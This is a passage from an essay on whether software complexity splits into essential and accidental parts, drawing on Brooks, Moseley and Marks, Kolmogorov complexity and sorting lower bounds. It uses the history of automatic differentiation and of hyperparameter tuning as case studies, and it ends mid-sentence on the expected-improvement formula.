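Comparing the accidental share now with the share in 1986 would not show whether the line has moved, because when a 100-hour project shrinks to 10 hours, programmers take on something larger. Luu cites the spellchecker, which was a serious engineering problem in the mid-1980s because machines were slow.

New tools also bring new work. Brooks noticed this in 1995, when some libraries had more than 3,000 reusable parts, many of which needed 10 to 20 settings. Programmers had to learn the parts and their settings before the library could save them any time. More recently, Lee has said that a cynic could count writing prompts for coding assistants as one more accidental difficulty.

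Suppose that after new tools remove the 90 hours, the team spends its next 100 hours on a harder project. Half go to deciding what the system should do, and half to learning libraries and tracing faults between machines. The accidental share on the timesheet falls from 60 percent to 50, but no one could tell from either timesheet that 90 of the old 100 hours were removable. Someone would have to redo the old project with the new tools to find that out.

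### Three guesses and how to measure

Brooks, Luu and James Bennett, who applied Brooks's argument to language models, have all guessed at the accidental share.

| | Accidental share | Ceiling implied | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 1995 | About half or less | About 2 at most | Opinion about software work in general |
| Luu, 2020 | Far above nine-tenths | Far above 10 | His own daily work |
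| Bennett, 2026 | Below half in many mature fields | Below 2 in those fields | Mainly his own work on web applications |

Bennett gave no number. The table's figure for him follows from his doubt that even a doubling is still possible in those fields, since a doubling requires a share of at least half.

All three figures are estimates, not measurements. Brooks offered his only as an opinion, and in the preface to the same book he said that since 1986 he had taught software engineering but done no research in it. He thought it significant that nobody had claimed an accidental share as large as nine-tenths. Luu now claims this for work with huge data sets. He also puts the share easily above nine-tenths for the microcode, assembly and DOS programs he has written, which he considers close to what some people faced in 1986.

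Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in people's work, since a person who spends the week asking clients what they want will report different hours from one who spends it querying logs. People also differ in which hours they classify as essential or accidental, and more data will not resolve that difference.

A measurement would require a fixed job and a sorting rule that two people could apply separately and get the same answer. Programmers of similar skill would then have to do the job again with later tools. If it took 100 hours the first time and 20 the second, the tools removed 80 percent of the original work. That figure is a minimum for how much tools can remove, because the next tool may remove more. The comparison also does not show whether the tools eliminated accidental hours or made the thinking faster.

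Brooks reports two observations of roughly this kind. The software consultant Capers Jones believed that structured methods made a threefold difference between two equivalent COBOL programs written ten years apart. Ed Yourdon, another consultant, saw people get a fivefold improvement from workstations and software tools. Taken literally, Yourdon's figure means that at least 80 of every 100 hours of work could be removed, which is hard to reconcile with Brooks's belief in 1986 that the conceptual work already took most of the time. But Brooks warns that productivity numbers are hard to define and calibrate, and Yourdon doesn't explain in his remark how he arrived at his.

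Debugging hours would be hard to classify on the timesheet, because a programmer usually doesn't know whether a bug is conceptual or representational until they find it. Observers could classify those hours afterwards if they recorded each bug's cause.

The gain possible from better tools also depends on whether overhead counts as accidental. Brooks cites data from International Computers Limited in which full-time programmers spent only about half their time on programming and debugging. Suppose 100 hours of work include 50 of overhead, 30 of accidental programming work and 20 of essential programming work. If better tools cannot reduce the overhead, they can raise productivity by a factor of at most 100/70, or about 1.4. If all the overhead counts as accidental, the limit is a factor of 5.

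The observers would also have to agree on what the fixed job was. For Luu's logs, it could be parsing the existing files or finding out what the machines had been doing. A company that sent the data straight to its metrics system would have found out what the machines had been doing without parsing any files.

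## The view that the line depends on how the problem is stated

Choosing between those two descriptions of the logs job also settles whether coping with the awkward files was essential. On the problem-relative view, a task is essential or accidental only relative to a stated problem. Some everyday definitions suggest this view. Google's *Simplicity*, a chapter for engineers who keep large services running, describes essential complexity as what nobody can remove from "a problem definition".

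This view combines parts of both rival views. Once the problem is stated, new tools do not move the line between essential and accidental complexity. But people can state the same work in many ways, and each statement puts the line in a different place.

### Only what the users need

*Out of the Tar Pit* (Moseley and Marks, 2006) gives a strict version of this view. It defines essential complexity as whatever is inherent in the users' problem, as the users see it, before any software exists. All other complexity is accidental. A difficulty is therefore accidental if there is any possible way to produce a system that the users would accept as correct without having to deal with it. By this test, loop counters are accidental, because users who have never heard of them cannot need them, and so are bits, electricity and computers themselves.

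To apply it, they imagine an ideal world in which calculation takes no time and a machine can run a precise statement of the requirements directly. Whatever a programmer would still have to write in that world is essential. They then examine what they consider the two main sources of trouble in large systems: state (information that a program stores and changes as it runs) and control (the order in which things happen).

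In a payroll program, hours worked and rates of pay come from outside, and the program will need them again, so storing them is essential. Users also want to see an employee's total pay for the year, but the program can recalculate it from the other records, so storing it is accidental. Control, the order in which operations run, is always accidental. Moseley and Marks give the example of three lines of code that calculate three unrelated values. The programmer doesn't care which comes first, but most languages impose an order. The compiler and anyone reading the code then have to work out whether that order matters.

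This reclassifies much of what Brooks counted as essence. Both sides treat speed as accidental, since Brooks had already put fitting a program into the machine's "space and speed constraints" among the accidental tasks, but they disagree about structure. Moseley and Marks share Brooks's worry about the many states a program can get into, but they believe most of those states exist only because programmers chose to store things they could have recalculated. Brooks also counted algorithms as essence. Moseley and Marks cite the equation "algorithm = logic + control" by Kowalski, a co-inventor of the programming language Prolog, and by their definition the control part of every algorithm is accidental.

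"Out of the Tar Pit" rejects Brooks's premise that most of the remaining complexity is essential. Much of the disagreement comes from how each side defines "essential", since neither measured the hours spent on each kind of complexity.

The definition needs a restriction, because the infrastructure in an ideal world might already include a finished payroll system, and then nothing about payroll would be essential. Moseley and Marks therefore require the imagined infrastructure to be general-purpose, but they don't say where general-purpose ends, which is the difficulty Luu raised about libraries and languages. They also admit that people can write precise requirements that no machine can run directly, such as a condition that no value of a certain kind exists. Someone then has to add a procedure, which makes the boundary "fuzzy" in theory, though they think it remains usable in practice.

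### Whose problem, and when

The definition also assumes that users understand the problem they want solved, which Moseley and Marks concede may be optimistic. Seemann retells Dan North's story of a project in which printing data was a core business requirement. The users put the printout next to their computers and typed the figures into another system. When someone asked whether they would prefer the data to appear there automatically, they could hardly believe it was possible. Page layout was essential if the problem was to print the data, but accidental if the problem was to get the data into the other system.

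Seemann concludes that there may be no essential complexity at all. He wrote the formula with a constant $E$ to dispute it, because he doubts there is a single reality for software to model. In one of his examples, a company agrees special terms with the German government for an unusually large order, and later someone else at the company agrees different terms with the French. No rule covers both deals. Jon Suda replied in the comments that even in an inventive project, people have to know what they want to achieve before anyone can build it. On this point Suda has the better argument. The company can decide that its program should either record whatever terms the salespeople agree or enforce one table of discounts. Either decision makes some work essential, even though nothing in the company's past required that decision.

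Someone still has to say who the users are and what they would accept. Kleppmann (2012), in *The complexity of user experience*, describes an online shop that wants its confirmation emails to read as natural prose and to mention only what applies to each customer. Its programmers build a grammar that covers 100 million combinations. Orders would still arrive without it, so by the "have to" test the grammar looks accidental. But Kleppmann argues that such details affect how customers feel, and therefore whether they come back. For a shop trying to win customers back, the grammar may be the whole purpose of the project.

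*Complex for Whom?* (2024) generalizes this by treating complexity as dependent on the observer. *Complexity Has to Live Somewhere* (2020), a post on Fred Hebert's blog "My bad opinions", gives a good example. Hebert helped design Rebar3, a tool for building programs in the language Erlang. The designers kept it simple by assuming that its users knew how Erlang projects are usually laid out. This made the tool easier for people who knew those conventions but harder for people still learning them.

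Hebert also writes that accidental complexity "is just essential complexity that shows its age". He means the patches people add when a tool no longer fits their needs, which everyone then has to learn. A payroll program might contain a converter for a tax office format that the office has since abandoned. The converter was essential when someone wrote it, and it survives because other programs now read its output. This convincingly explains where some accidental complexity comes from, but it doesn't cover cases like the forced order of three unrelated calculations, which was never essential to anyone's problem.

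Hebert also says that people can only move complexity around, although earlier in the post he acknowledges that restructuring can remove some. Moving it can still save a lot of work. When a language manages memory automatically, its designers deal with that problem once, and thousands of programmers no longer have to.

### One job under three statements

Three people working on a program that reads medical scans could describe the same week's work in different ways. The one who maintains the mathematical code has been told to "compute the gradient of this function", a colleague has to "train a network with under 5% error", and their manager has promised to "tell the clinic which scans need a second look".

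Under the first statement, the gradient is what somebody asked for, so knowing which function and which parameters they meant is essential. Doing the calculus by hand is accidental even here, because any procedure that produces the right numbers will do. (In a calculus exam, where the problem is to show the working, it would be essential.)

The second statement doesn't mention a gradient. A program could satisfy it without computing one, by changing the parameters at random and keeping the changes that lower the error. This might take a very long time, but speed doesn't count under the strict test. The gradient is now accidental, along with the learning rate and the arrangement of layers, because any choice that gets the error below 5% is acceptable. The definition of an error and the choice of scans to measure it on are essential.

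Under the third statement, the network becomes accidental too, because the clinic has no reason to care whether a network or a set of written rules picks out the scans. The third statement also drops the 5% target, which may have been the wrong target. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 scans need a second look. A network that never flags anything makes 40 mistakes, an error of 4%, so it satisfies the second statement but is useless to the clinic. Another network flags 90 scans, including 38 of the 40. It makes 54 mistakes (52 false alarms and 2 misses), an error of 5.4%, so it fails the second statement, even though a clinic with time to recheck 90 scans would much prefer it.

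| Task | "Compute the gradient of this function" | "Train a network with under 5% error" | "Tell the clinic which scans need a second look" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying which gradient is wanted | Essential | Accidental | Accidental |
| Doing the calculus by hand | Accidental | Accidental | Accidental |
| Choosing the learning rate and layers | Not part of the job | Accidental | Accidental |
| Getting a network below 5% error | Not part of the job | Essential | Accidental |
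| Deciding how many misses and false alarms to accept | Already decided | Already decided | Essential |

The line can move between columns even though the tools stay the same, which the tool-relative view does not explain. The last row also shows how a narrow problem statement can hide essential work. Whoever wrote "under 5% error" had already decided, perhaps without noticing, that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

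### Whether anyone can make the line exact

Once the statement is fixed, it might seem possible to calculate how much of a program is essential. Teodorescu tries to do this by defining the complexity of a problem $P$ as that of its simplest solution:

$$C(P) = \min_i C(S_i)$$

Here $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ are the solutions, and any complexity a solution has beyond the minimum is accidental. Teodorescu then proposes a solution that fits almost any problem, which is to try every possible output until one passes a set of tests that express the requirements. Its complexity is 1 for the search routine plus the complexity of the tests. For sorting a list, he gets 1 + 5 + 5 = 11. He scores an ordinary sorting routine at 22, using a somewhat different count, and calls this 4.4 times the complexity of the problem. That ratio takes the problem's complexity to be 5, but with his own total of 11 the ratio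 is 2.

The result depends heavily on what the statement includes. Unless it includes a speed requirement, trying every arrangement is an acceptable way to sort. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 billion billion arrangements, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 77 years. The tests can also miss errors. One of Teodorescu's, which he offers only as a sketch, requires every original value to appear in the result, so a program that turned 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2 would pass. Catching this error takes a stricter test, which may well raise the score.

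The minimum itself poses a deeper difficulty because it covers every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of. Any particular solution shows that the problem is at most that complex, but can't rule out a simpler one.

Steve Lukasik had pressed Brooks about this gap. "Yesterday's complexity is tomorrow's order," he wrote, and he thought this might apply even to the disorder of organisations. In his 1995 reply, Brooks admitted that he could not provide the missing theory, which would do for static structures what Claude Shannon's theory does for streams of communication. Shannon's theory measures a message by how improbable it was among all the messages a source might have sent. That helps an engineer design a telephone line, but it doesn't directly measure the information in one finished program.

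Mathematicians had in fact had a measure for single objects since the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols $x$, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

$U$ is a fixed programming language, $p$ is a program in that language, and $|p|$ is its length in bits. The choice of language matters only up to a constant, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for another.

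A program of a few lines can calculate the first million digits of pi, though the digits look random and someone who didn't recognise them might think that any program to print them had to contain them all. Running the short program shows that nearly all of that length was unnecessary. Proving that no shorter program exists is harder. Trying all the shorter programs doesn't work in general, because some of them run forever, and no general method can tell those apart from the ones that are merely slow.

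A short argument shows that no cleverer method exists either. Suppose a program could calculate $K$ for any string. Someone could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose $K$ is greater than a million. If the two together come to 10,000 bits, a 10,000-bit program has printed a string that, by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. So the first program cannot exist. (If it were longer, a higher threshold would produce the same contradiction.)

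Mathematicians know that most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand of any given length has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. But Gregory Chaitin proved that, for any sound set of axioms, there is a limit such that nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds it.

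Kolmogorov complexity does not measure programmers' work, because the shortest program may be unreadable and take years to find, and users usually accept many different outputs. But the "have to" test is one-sided in the same way, since showing that a difficulty is essential means ruling out every alternative. The kind of proof that would have answered Lukasik may not exist for software in general.

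### Where people have proved a lower bound

For some narrow problems, people have ruled out every alternative. In comparison sorting, a program can learn about the items only by asking which of two is larger. Four items can start in 24 different orders. Each comparison has two possible answers, so four comparisons can distinguish at most 16 orders, and every method will sometimes need a fifth. In general, $n$ items have $n!$ orders, and $k$ comparisons can distinguish at most $2^k$, so

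$$k \ge \log_2(n!).$$

For 1,000 items, this means at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977, so future methods can improve on it very little. Similar proofs exist for other tasks. Finding the largest of $n$ items, for example, takes at least $n-1$ comparisons, because every other item has to lose at least one comparison.

Even these limits depend on how the problem is stated. If the items are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can count how often each number occurs and write the list out in order, without comparing any two items. The limit for comparison sorting is still true, but it doesn't apply to this program. The limit also concerns the number of steps a machine takes, not how hard the program is for a person to understand. Moseley and Marks warn against confusing the two, since a program of a few lines can be easy to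 understand and still take extremely long to run.

Shannon's theory gives a limit closer to Brooks's concerns. Suppose a client's request for a payroll system leaves 20 yes-or-no choices open, each equally likely to go either way and independent of the others, so that more than a million systems are possible. However good a tool is, it has less than one chance in a million of building the right system from the request alone, and it needs at least 20 more yes-or-no answers to be sure. Real choices are easier to guess because companies tend to do what similar companies do, and a tool that has information about those companies will need fewer answers on average. So the limit is fixed only for the part of the client's wishes that can't be inferred from any other source.

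### Forecasting from a movable line

A line between essential and accidental complexity that moves whenever someone restates the problem looks useless for forecasting. If a tool takes over a task on the essential list, a defender of the distinction can say that the real problem was a broader one. *Simplify vs Manage Complexity* recommends restating the problem as a practical technique, advising readers either to deal with the essential complexity of a domain or to change the domain so that the essential problem changes. That may be good engineering advice, but a forecaster who restated the problem after the event would be cheating.

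The reply is to write down the problem statement first and not change it afterward. Suppose the statement is "train a network with under 5% error", together with a definition of an error. Before any tool for the job existed, someone could have noted that this statement doesn't require a person to choose the learning rate, so nothing in the problem rules out automating that choice. They could also have predicted that somebody must supply the information that defines an error. A tool that reliably found the intended definition without that information would prove this second prediction wrong.

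These forecasts have no dates. Random search shows that a network can be trained without gradients in principle, but not whether a practical substitute is five years away or fifty. The forecasts also rule out very little, because under the strict test almost everything except the problem statement is accidental. Adding a limit such as "within a day, on one computer" would make the forecast bolder, since random search would probably fail. But then anyone who called gradients essential would need to prove that no other method is fast enough, and such proofs are rare.

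The problem statement also seldom stays the same during a real project. In *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, his summary of his own book, Brooks says that users' needs, and their perception of those needs, change as people build, test and use the program. The clinic might discover in the first month that it has time for only 50 second looks in every 1,000 scans. A forecast about the original request would then concern a problem that nobody has any more. "Compute the gradient of this function" is much easier to hold fixed, because the right answer is the same list of numbers no matter who asks or when.

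## Deriving gradients by hand

For decades, researchers worked out that list of numbers with pencil and paper. Take a very small network with input $x$, right answer $y$ and two parameters, $w$ and $b$. Its error is

$$L = (s(wx+b) - y)^2,$$

where $s$ is the logistic function, $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If $p$ stands for the network's output, $s(wx+b)$, the rules of calculus give

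$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 2(p-y)\,p(1-p)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2(p-y)\,p(1-p).$$

The researcher then typed these formulas into a program and checked them, because a program with a wrong sign in its gradient still runs. The usual check, called finite differences, was to change one parameter slightly and measure how much the error changed. With $w = 0.5$, $x = 2$, $b = 0$ and $y = 1$, the error is 0.072329. Raising $w$ to 0.501 lowers the error to 0.072118, a slope of about −0.211. The formula gives −0.212, so it is probably right.

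Changing the model meant doing all this again. If the researcher replaced the squared error with $-\ln p$, a common choice when the right answer is 1, the formula for $w$ became $(p-1)x$, which needed new code and a new check. Larger networks had many layers of such formulas, each depending on the ones after it. Baydin, Pearlmutter and Radul (2015), in *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, reported that researchers introducing new models still spent considerable effort on such derivations, and called the work time-consuming and error-prone.

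### Running the chain rule backwards

With automatic differentiation, a program does this work. Any numerical calculation, however long, is a sequence of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, each with a known slope. By the chain rule, when a change passes through several operations in a row, their slopes multiply, so the program needs only a library of slopes and a record of which operations ran.

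Neural network training uses the reverse mode, which has two passes. The forward pass calculates the error and keeps every intermediate value. The backward pass works back from the error to find how much a small change in each of those values would change the error. In this table for the small network, the values run from top to bottom and the effects from bottom to top.

| Operation | Value | Effect on $L$ of a small change in this value |
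|---|---|---|
| $t = w \times x$ | 1 | −0.106 × 1 = −0.106 |
| $z = t + b$ | 1 | −0.538 × 0.197 = −0.106 |
| $p = s(z)$ | 0.731 | −0.538 × 1 = −0.538 |
| $e = p - y$ | −0.269 | 1 × 2$e$ = −0.538 |
| $L = e^2$ | 0.072 | 1 |

The effect of $L$ on itself is 1. The slope of $e^2$ is $2e$, so the effect of $e$ is −0.538. Subtracting $y$ doesn't change the slope, so the effect of $p$ is also −0.538. The slope of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$, or 0.197, so the effect of $z$ is −0.538 × 0.197, or −0.106. Adding $b$ has a slope of 1, so the gradient for $b$ is also −0.106. Because $x$ is 2, changing $w$ changes $t$ by twice as much, so the gradient for $w$ is −0.212. Both gradients are negative, so raising either parameter would lower the error.

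When a value affects the result along more than one path, the program adds each path's contribution to the derivative. Baydin and colleagues use the function $\ln x_1 + x_1x_2 - \sin x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$. The product contributes 2 to the derivative with respect to $x_2$ and the sine term contributes −0.284, for a total of 1.716.

Automatic differentiation differs from symbolic differentiation, in which a computer algebra system turns a formula into a formula for its derivative. Symbolic differentiation needs the whole model as a formula, and the derivative can be exponentially longer than the original. Automatic differentiation works with numbers and follows the operations that ran, so a program can contain loops and branches. People can differentiate a whole training run with respect to its learning rate.

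### Why the whole gradient is cheap

Finite differences could also produce a gradient without calculus, but they need a separate evaluation for every parameter, plus one to start from. If a network has a million parameters and one evaluation takes a millisecond, a gradient takes about 17 minutes with finite differences and a few milliseconds with reverse mode.

The reason is that each operation in the forward pass has one matching step in the backward pass, and that step costs at most a fixed multiple of the operation. If the forward pass multiplies $a$ by $b$, the backward pass needs two multiplications, one to find the effect of $a$ and one to find the effect of $b$. One multiplication has become three, and this stays true however many parameters the network has. The mathematician Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, writes the general result as

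$$\text{cost}(\nabla f) \le \omega \times \text{cost}(f),$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the function $f$ and $\omega$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. In a later edition of their survey, Baydin and colleagues give a guaranteed limit of 6 and a typical value of 2 to 3. They also timed a function of 50 variables. Its gradient took about twice as long as the function itself in reverse mode, and almost 29 times as long with finite differences.

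This saving depends on the calculation ending in a single number, the error. Griewank points out that a function with many outputs can have far more derivatives than operations. A function with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs can take only about 2,000 multiplications to calculate, but it has a million derivatives, and no future tool can avoid filling them in.

Reverse mode also uses a lot of memory, because the backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate values in reverse order. A program can use less memory by storing only some of these values and recalculating the rest. In one case that Baydin and colleagues cite, this cut memory use by up to 95 percent but increased computing time by 33 percent.

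### From Wengert to PyTorch

Most of these ideas are much older than the machine learning software that uses them. Wengert, at General Electric, described forward-mode automatic differentiation in *A Simple Automatic Derivative Evaluation Program* (1964). The programmer wrote a function as a series of calls to library subroutines, each of which returned both a value and a derivative. Programmers no longer had to derive the gradient by hand, but they had to run the program once for each input variable to compute it.

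Several people found the reverse mode independently. Griewank credits Gerardi Ostrowski, who used it on models of chemical processes in the 1960s, and Seppo Linnainmaa of Helsinki. Linnainmaa told Griewank that he had the idea one afternoon in 1970 in a Copenhagen park. He wanted to know how much a rounding error in one step of a calculation would change the final result, which is what the backward pass calculates. He didn't publish any of this work in English until 1976, and he didn't promote it as an efficient way to get gradients.

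Speelpenning made the process fully automatic in *Compiling Fast Partial Derivatives of Functions Given by Algorithms* (1980). His system, Jake, took an ordinary program with any control flow and generated a second program that calculated the gradient. On the machine he tested, it beat finite differences once a function had more than eight variables. He noted that this needed only the compiler technology of the day, not automatic theorem proving or heuristic search.

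But many people who could have used it did not know that gradients take little computation. In 1982 Phil Wolfe, a specialist in optimization, was still correcting the common belief that computing a gradient in $n$ variables takes about $n+1$ times as much work as computing the function. He put the usual ratio at 1.5. Griewank rediscovered the reverse mode in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much work as the function. In *On Automatic Differentiation*, Griewank (1989) described its advantages over symbolic differentiation and finite differences.

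David Rumelhart and his colleagues made backpropagation famous in 1986, though several people had found it before them. Backpropagation is reverse mode applied to the error of a neural network. Most researchers still derived and coded the backward pass by hand for each network. Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun were among the exceptions. By 1988 they had built SN, a neural network simulator that included automatic differentiation and a general-purpose programming language.

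General adoption came with machine learning frameworks. Baydin and colleagues cite papers from 2012 for Theano, 2016 for Autograd and TensorFlow, and 2017 for PyTorch. In Theano and early TensorFlow, users described a model in a special mini-language. Autograd and PyTorch let them write an ordinary program and recorded its operations as it ran. The first of these frameworks came about three decades after Jake.

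This delay had several causes. Baydin and colleagues describe researchers in automatic differentiation and in neural networks as two communities that stayed apart although their histories were closely connected. The software also had to be well written, because a careless implementation could make a calculation ten times slower. Demand was probably lower at first, too, since a researcher who used the same kind of network for years had to derive its gradient only once.

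### Drudgery that took skill

People who wrote about deriving gradients by hand mostly described it as drudgery. Wengert offered his program for cases where deriving the formulas was "laborious", and for finding mistakes in derivatives that people had already coded by hand. In *Lecture 6*, notes for a University of Toronto course from around 2019, Grosse calls the hand procedure "entirely mechanical". He is surprised that machine learning researchers took so long to adopt automatic differentiation "despite spending countless hours calculating derivatives". He also says that coding backpropagation by hand is like writing assembly language, worth doing a couple of times to understand what happens underneath.

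Wengert and Grosse weren't neutral about deriving gradients by hand. Wengert was presenting a replacement for it, and Grosse was teaching students to use one. Someone who had just spent a month deriving the gradients of a new model might have described the work with more respect.

Deriving gradients by hand could take skill without taking judgment. It required knowledge of calculus, and doing it efficiently meant noticing which quantities the function and its derivatives shared. But two competent people starting from the same function had to get the same numbers. Mathematicians also saw very early that differentiation could be done by following rules, and Baydin and colleagues trace the idea of doing it mechanically to Leibniz in 1685.

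The creative part was finding the reverse mode, which had to happen only once, although it happened several times. Weather and ocean scientists went through a similar change. They used the reverse mode early, but according to Griewank they had to write the backward code for each model by hand, and the repeated effort eventually led people to build compilers that wrote it.

### What the case does to the three views

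This history is a problem for the tool-relative view. Many machine learning researchers in 2000 knew of no tool for gradients, so on this view they should have regarded derivations as part of the inherent difficulty of their subject. In the descriptions we have, the work is tedious instead. Given who wrote those descriptions, they are modest evidence against the view.

The dates are a bigger problem for the strict version of the view, in which "essential" means whatever existing tools cannot do. Under that version, calculating a gradient by the reverse mode became accidental in 1980, when Jake could do it, even though the calculation itself had not changed. Drawing the line by which tools people know about may match how they use the terms, but the same derivation could then be accidental for a numerical analyst and essential for a neural network researcher, even though both would be doing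 the same work.

The fixed-line view does better, because a defender who knew calculus could have classified the task correctly in 1950, without seeing any tool. The test was whether the client had already supplied the information that determines the answer. Once someone has written down a function and listed its parameters, the gradient is fully determined, at least where the function is smooth.

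The problem-relative view gives the same answer when the problem is "compute the gradient of this function". The two views differ only over the gradient itself, which is accidental on the problem-relative view once the problem is to train a network. The history of automatic differentiation doesn't show which view is right, because everyone involved agreed on what they were trying to calculate.

Classifying the work correctly would also not have shown when people would stop doing it. A reader of Wengert's paper who concluded that people would one day stop deriving gradients by hand would have been right, but might have waited fifty years to see it happen in machine learning.

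It also would not have shown the size of the gain. Even a record of the hours researchers spent on derivations would have left out the models they never tried. Luu's objection about jobs that nobody attempts applies here. *Wengert's numerical method for partial derivatives, orbit determination and quasilinearization*, a follow-up in the same journal, already observed that the method made it possible to treat large systems of equations that people might not otherwise take on. Griewank complained in 2012 that engineers commonly simplified their models so that they could optimize them without derivatives. Grosse credits the new frameworks with greatly expanding the range and complexity of the networks that people could train.

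### What people still had to do

Automatic differentiation differentiates the program it receives, which may not be the function the programmer had in mind. Suppose a programmer speeds up the logistic function by looking up its values in a table and rounding to the nearest entry. The output is nearly right, but it stays constant between entries, so its slope there is zero and the network learns nothing. Baydin and colleagues advise people to approximate the derivative instead of differentiating the approximation, which requires someone to know that the two differ.

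Formulas that are correct on paper can also fail in a computer, which stores numbers with limited range and precision. A program that calculates $\ln(e^{1000} + e^{1000})$ directly will usually fail, because $e^{1000}$ is too large for the standard number format. Factoring out $e^{1000}$ first gives $1000 + \ln 2$, or about 1000.693. This rearrangement, called the log-sum-exp trick, is so common in machine learning that libraries now include it. But differentiation can add numerical problems that the original calculation didn't have, as when a program adds many large gradients that should almost cancel.

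Some functions also have no single slope at the point where a program needs one. The absolute value of $x$ has a slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it, so whoever writes the library has to choose a value at zero. Random choices are harder to handle. If a network picks one of three actions at random, a tiny change in its parameters usually leaves the action the same and occasionally switches it, so the action doesn't vary smoothly and the chain rule can't be applied to it directly. Researchers have devised several ways to estimate a useful gradient in such cases, which differ in how widely they apply and how noisy they are. Asking for "the gradient" therefore doesn't fully specify what to compute, and people still have to make some of the choices.

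People also write custom gradients to save computing resources. Grosse's example is RevNets, networks that use a special backward pass to avoid storing their intermediate values. PyTorch and JAX, a later framework related to Autograd, still accept hand-written gradient rules in 2026. For an ordinary smooth function, though, an AI coding agent could write the rule, test it automatically with finite differences and correct it without a person's judgment at each step.

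Failed training is harder to hand over to software because training can fail even when the gradient is correct. If the small network starts at $w = -5$ instead of 0.5, its output is about 0.00005 when the right answer is 1, which is almost as wrong as it can be. Yet the gradient for $w$ is only −0.00018, because the logistic function is nearly flat there. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ moves by about 0.00002 per step, and the network appears stuck. With $-\ln p$ as the error, the gradient at the same point is about −2, roughly 11,000 times larger.

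Finite differences would confirm both gradients, so this check can't determine which error to use. Whoever investigates has to notice that the output is stuck on the flat part of the curve and decide whether to change the error, the starting value of $w$ or the learning rate. An agent could try all three and compare the results, but someone would first have to specify what counts as a better result.

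## Tuning hyperparameters

In a small enough network, calculus can supply the learning rate too. The one-parameter network that reached 5.2 with a rate of 0.1, and overshot to 11.6 with a rate of 0.3, would have reached the right answer, 6, in one step with a rate of 0.125. That rate can be worked out before training from the formula for the network's error, but nobody has such a formula for a network with a million parameters. Somebody has to pick a value, train the network, look at the result and try again. The same goes for other hyperparameters, such as the number of units in a layer.

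### The job of humans

Researchers writing about tuning around 2010 described it as a skill. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) called it a "black art" that often required expert experience and unwritten rules of thumb. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011) counted between ten and perhaps fifty hyperparameters in the models of the day, and said the difficulty of tuning them made research on such models "more of an art than a science".

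The best description of the skill comes from Hugo Larochelle and his colleagues, who in 2007 tuned deep belief networks, an early kind of network with several layers. Bergstra and Bengio quote it at length in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012) and consider it typical of several research groups. Larochelle's team began with a fairly small network and tried a few learning rates, usually between 0.1 and 0.0001. They used the trend in the first results to choose the next values, and once the learning rates looked right, they considered making every layer bigger. They spent most of their time on learning rates because they had found these mattered more than the network's size. They ran 102 trials on one data set but only 13 on another, where they found a good result early.

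Tuning took judgment in a way that deriving a gradient did not. Two competent people could try different values, stop at different points and end up with different networks. But Bergstra and colleagues explain that people did the tuning because few trials could be run, and humans "can be very efficient in regimes where only a few trials are possible". That reason disappears when many trials become practical. Like Wengert, all these researchers were offering a replacement for the manual work, and "black art" is as much a complaint as a compliment. Their accounts are good evidence that tuning took expertise, but they did not claim that people would always have to do it.

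### Grids and random trials

In grid search, a person lists a few values for each setting and a program trains a model with every combination. Snoek and colleagues repeated one grid, for a model that sorts documents by topic, that had 6 × 6 × 8 = 288 combinations. Each took five to ten hours, so the grid took 60 to 120 days of processor time. The program runs and compares the trials, but the person still has to choose the values, and researchers usually tuned by hand first to find out which were worth listing. Each new setting also multiplies the number of combinations. Deep belief networks had up to 32 settings, and trying just two values of each could take more than four billion trials.

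In random search, the person chooses only a range for each setting, and the program draws values from it. This usually works better than a grid because most settings hardly matter. Suppose there are two settings and only the learning rate affects the result. A grid of nine trials tests three learning rates, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different ones.

Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with grid search on simple networks with seven settings, using eight sets of images. Eight random trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100 trials. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the results and found that only one to four settings mattered much for any one data set. The learning rate always mattered, while the number of units mattered on some data sets and a penalty that keeps parameters small mattered on others. An expert who knew which settings would matter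 could have designed a good grid, but those settings differed even between fairly similar data sets.

A short calculation shows how many random trials are enough. Each trial has a 5 percent chance of landing in the best 5 percent of the space searched, so the chance that all 60 miss it is $0.95^{60}$, and the chance that at least one lands there is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.954.$$

The number of settings doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same for two settings or thirty. Landing in the best 1 percent with the same confidence takes about 300 trials.

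The formula refers only to the best 5 percent of the space someone chose to search. If every good learning rate lies outside that space, even the best of 60 trials will be bad. Someone also has to know which scale makes sense, because the scale affects which values are tried. A program that draws learning rates evenly between 0.001 and 10 will pick a value above 1 about 90 percent of the time. If it draws evenly by powers of ten, as Bergstra and Bengio did, three quarters of its values will be below 1.

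Random search did less well against Larochelle's team. With 128 trials on each of eight data sets, it found a better deep belief network on one, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The team had used only 41 trials on average. They could use earlier results to choose the next trial, whereas random search chooses each trial without using earlier results.

### A program that learns from its trials

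Bayesian optimization automates that learning. After a few trials, the program fits a statistical model that predicts the error for any combination of settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It uses these predictions to choose the next combination, trains the network with it, refits the model with the new result, and repeats.

A common rule for choosing is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far if a failure to beat it counts as zero. If the model predicts an error of $\mu$ with uncertainty $\sigma$, and the best error so far is $f$, the expected improvement is

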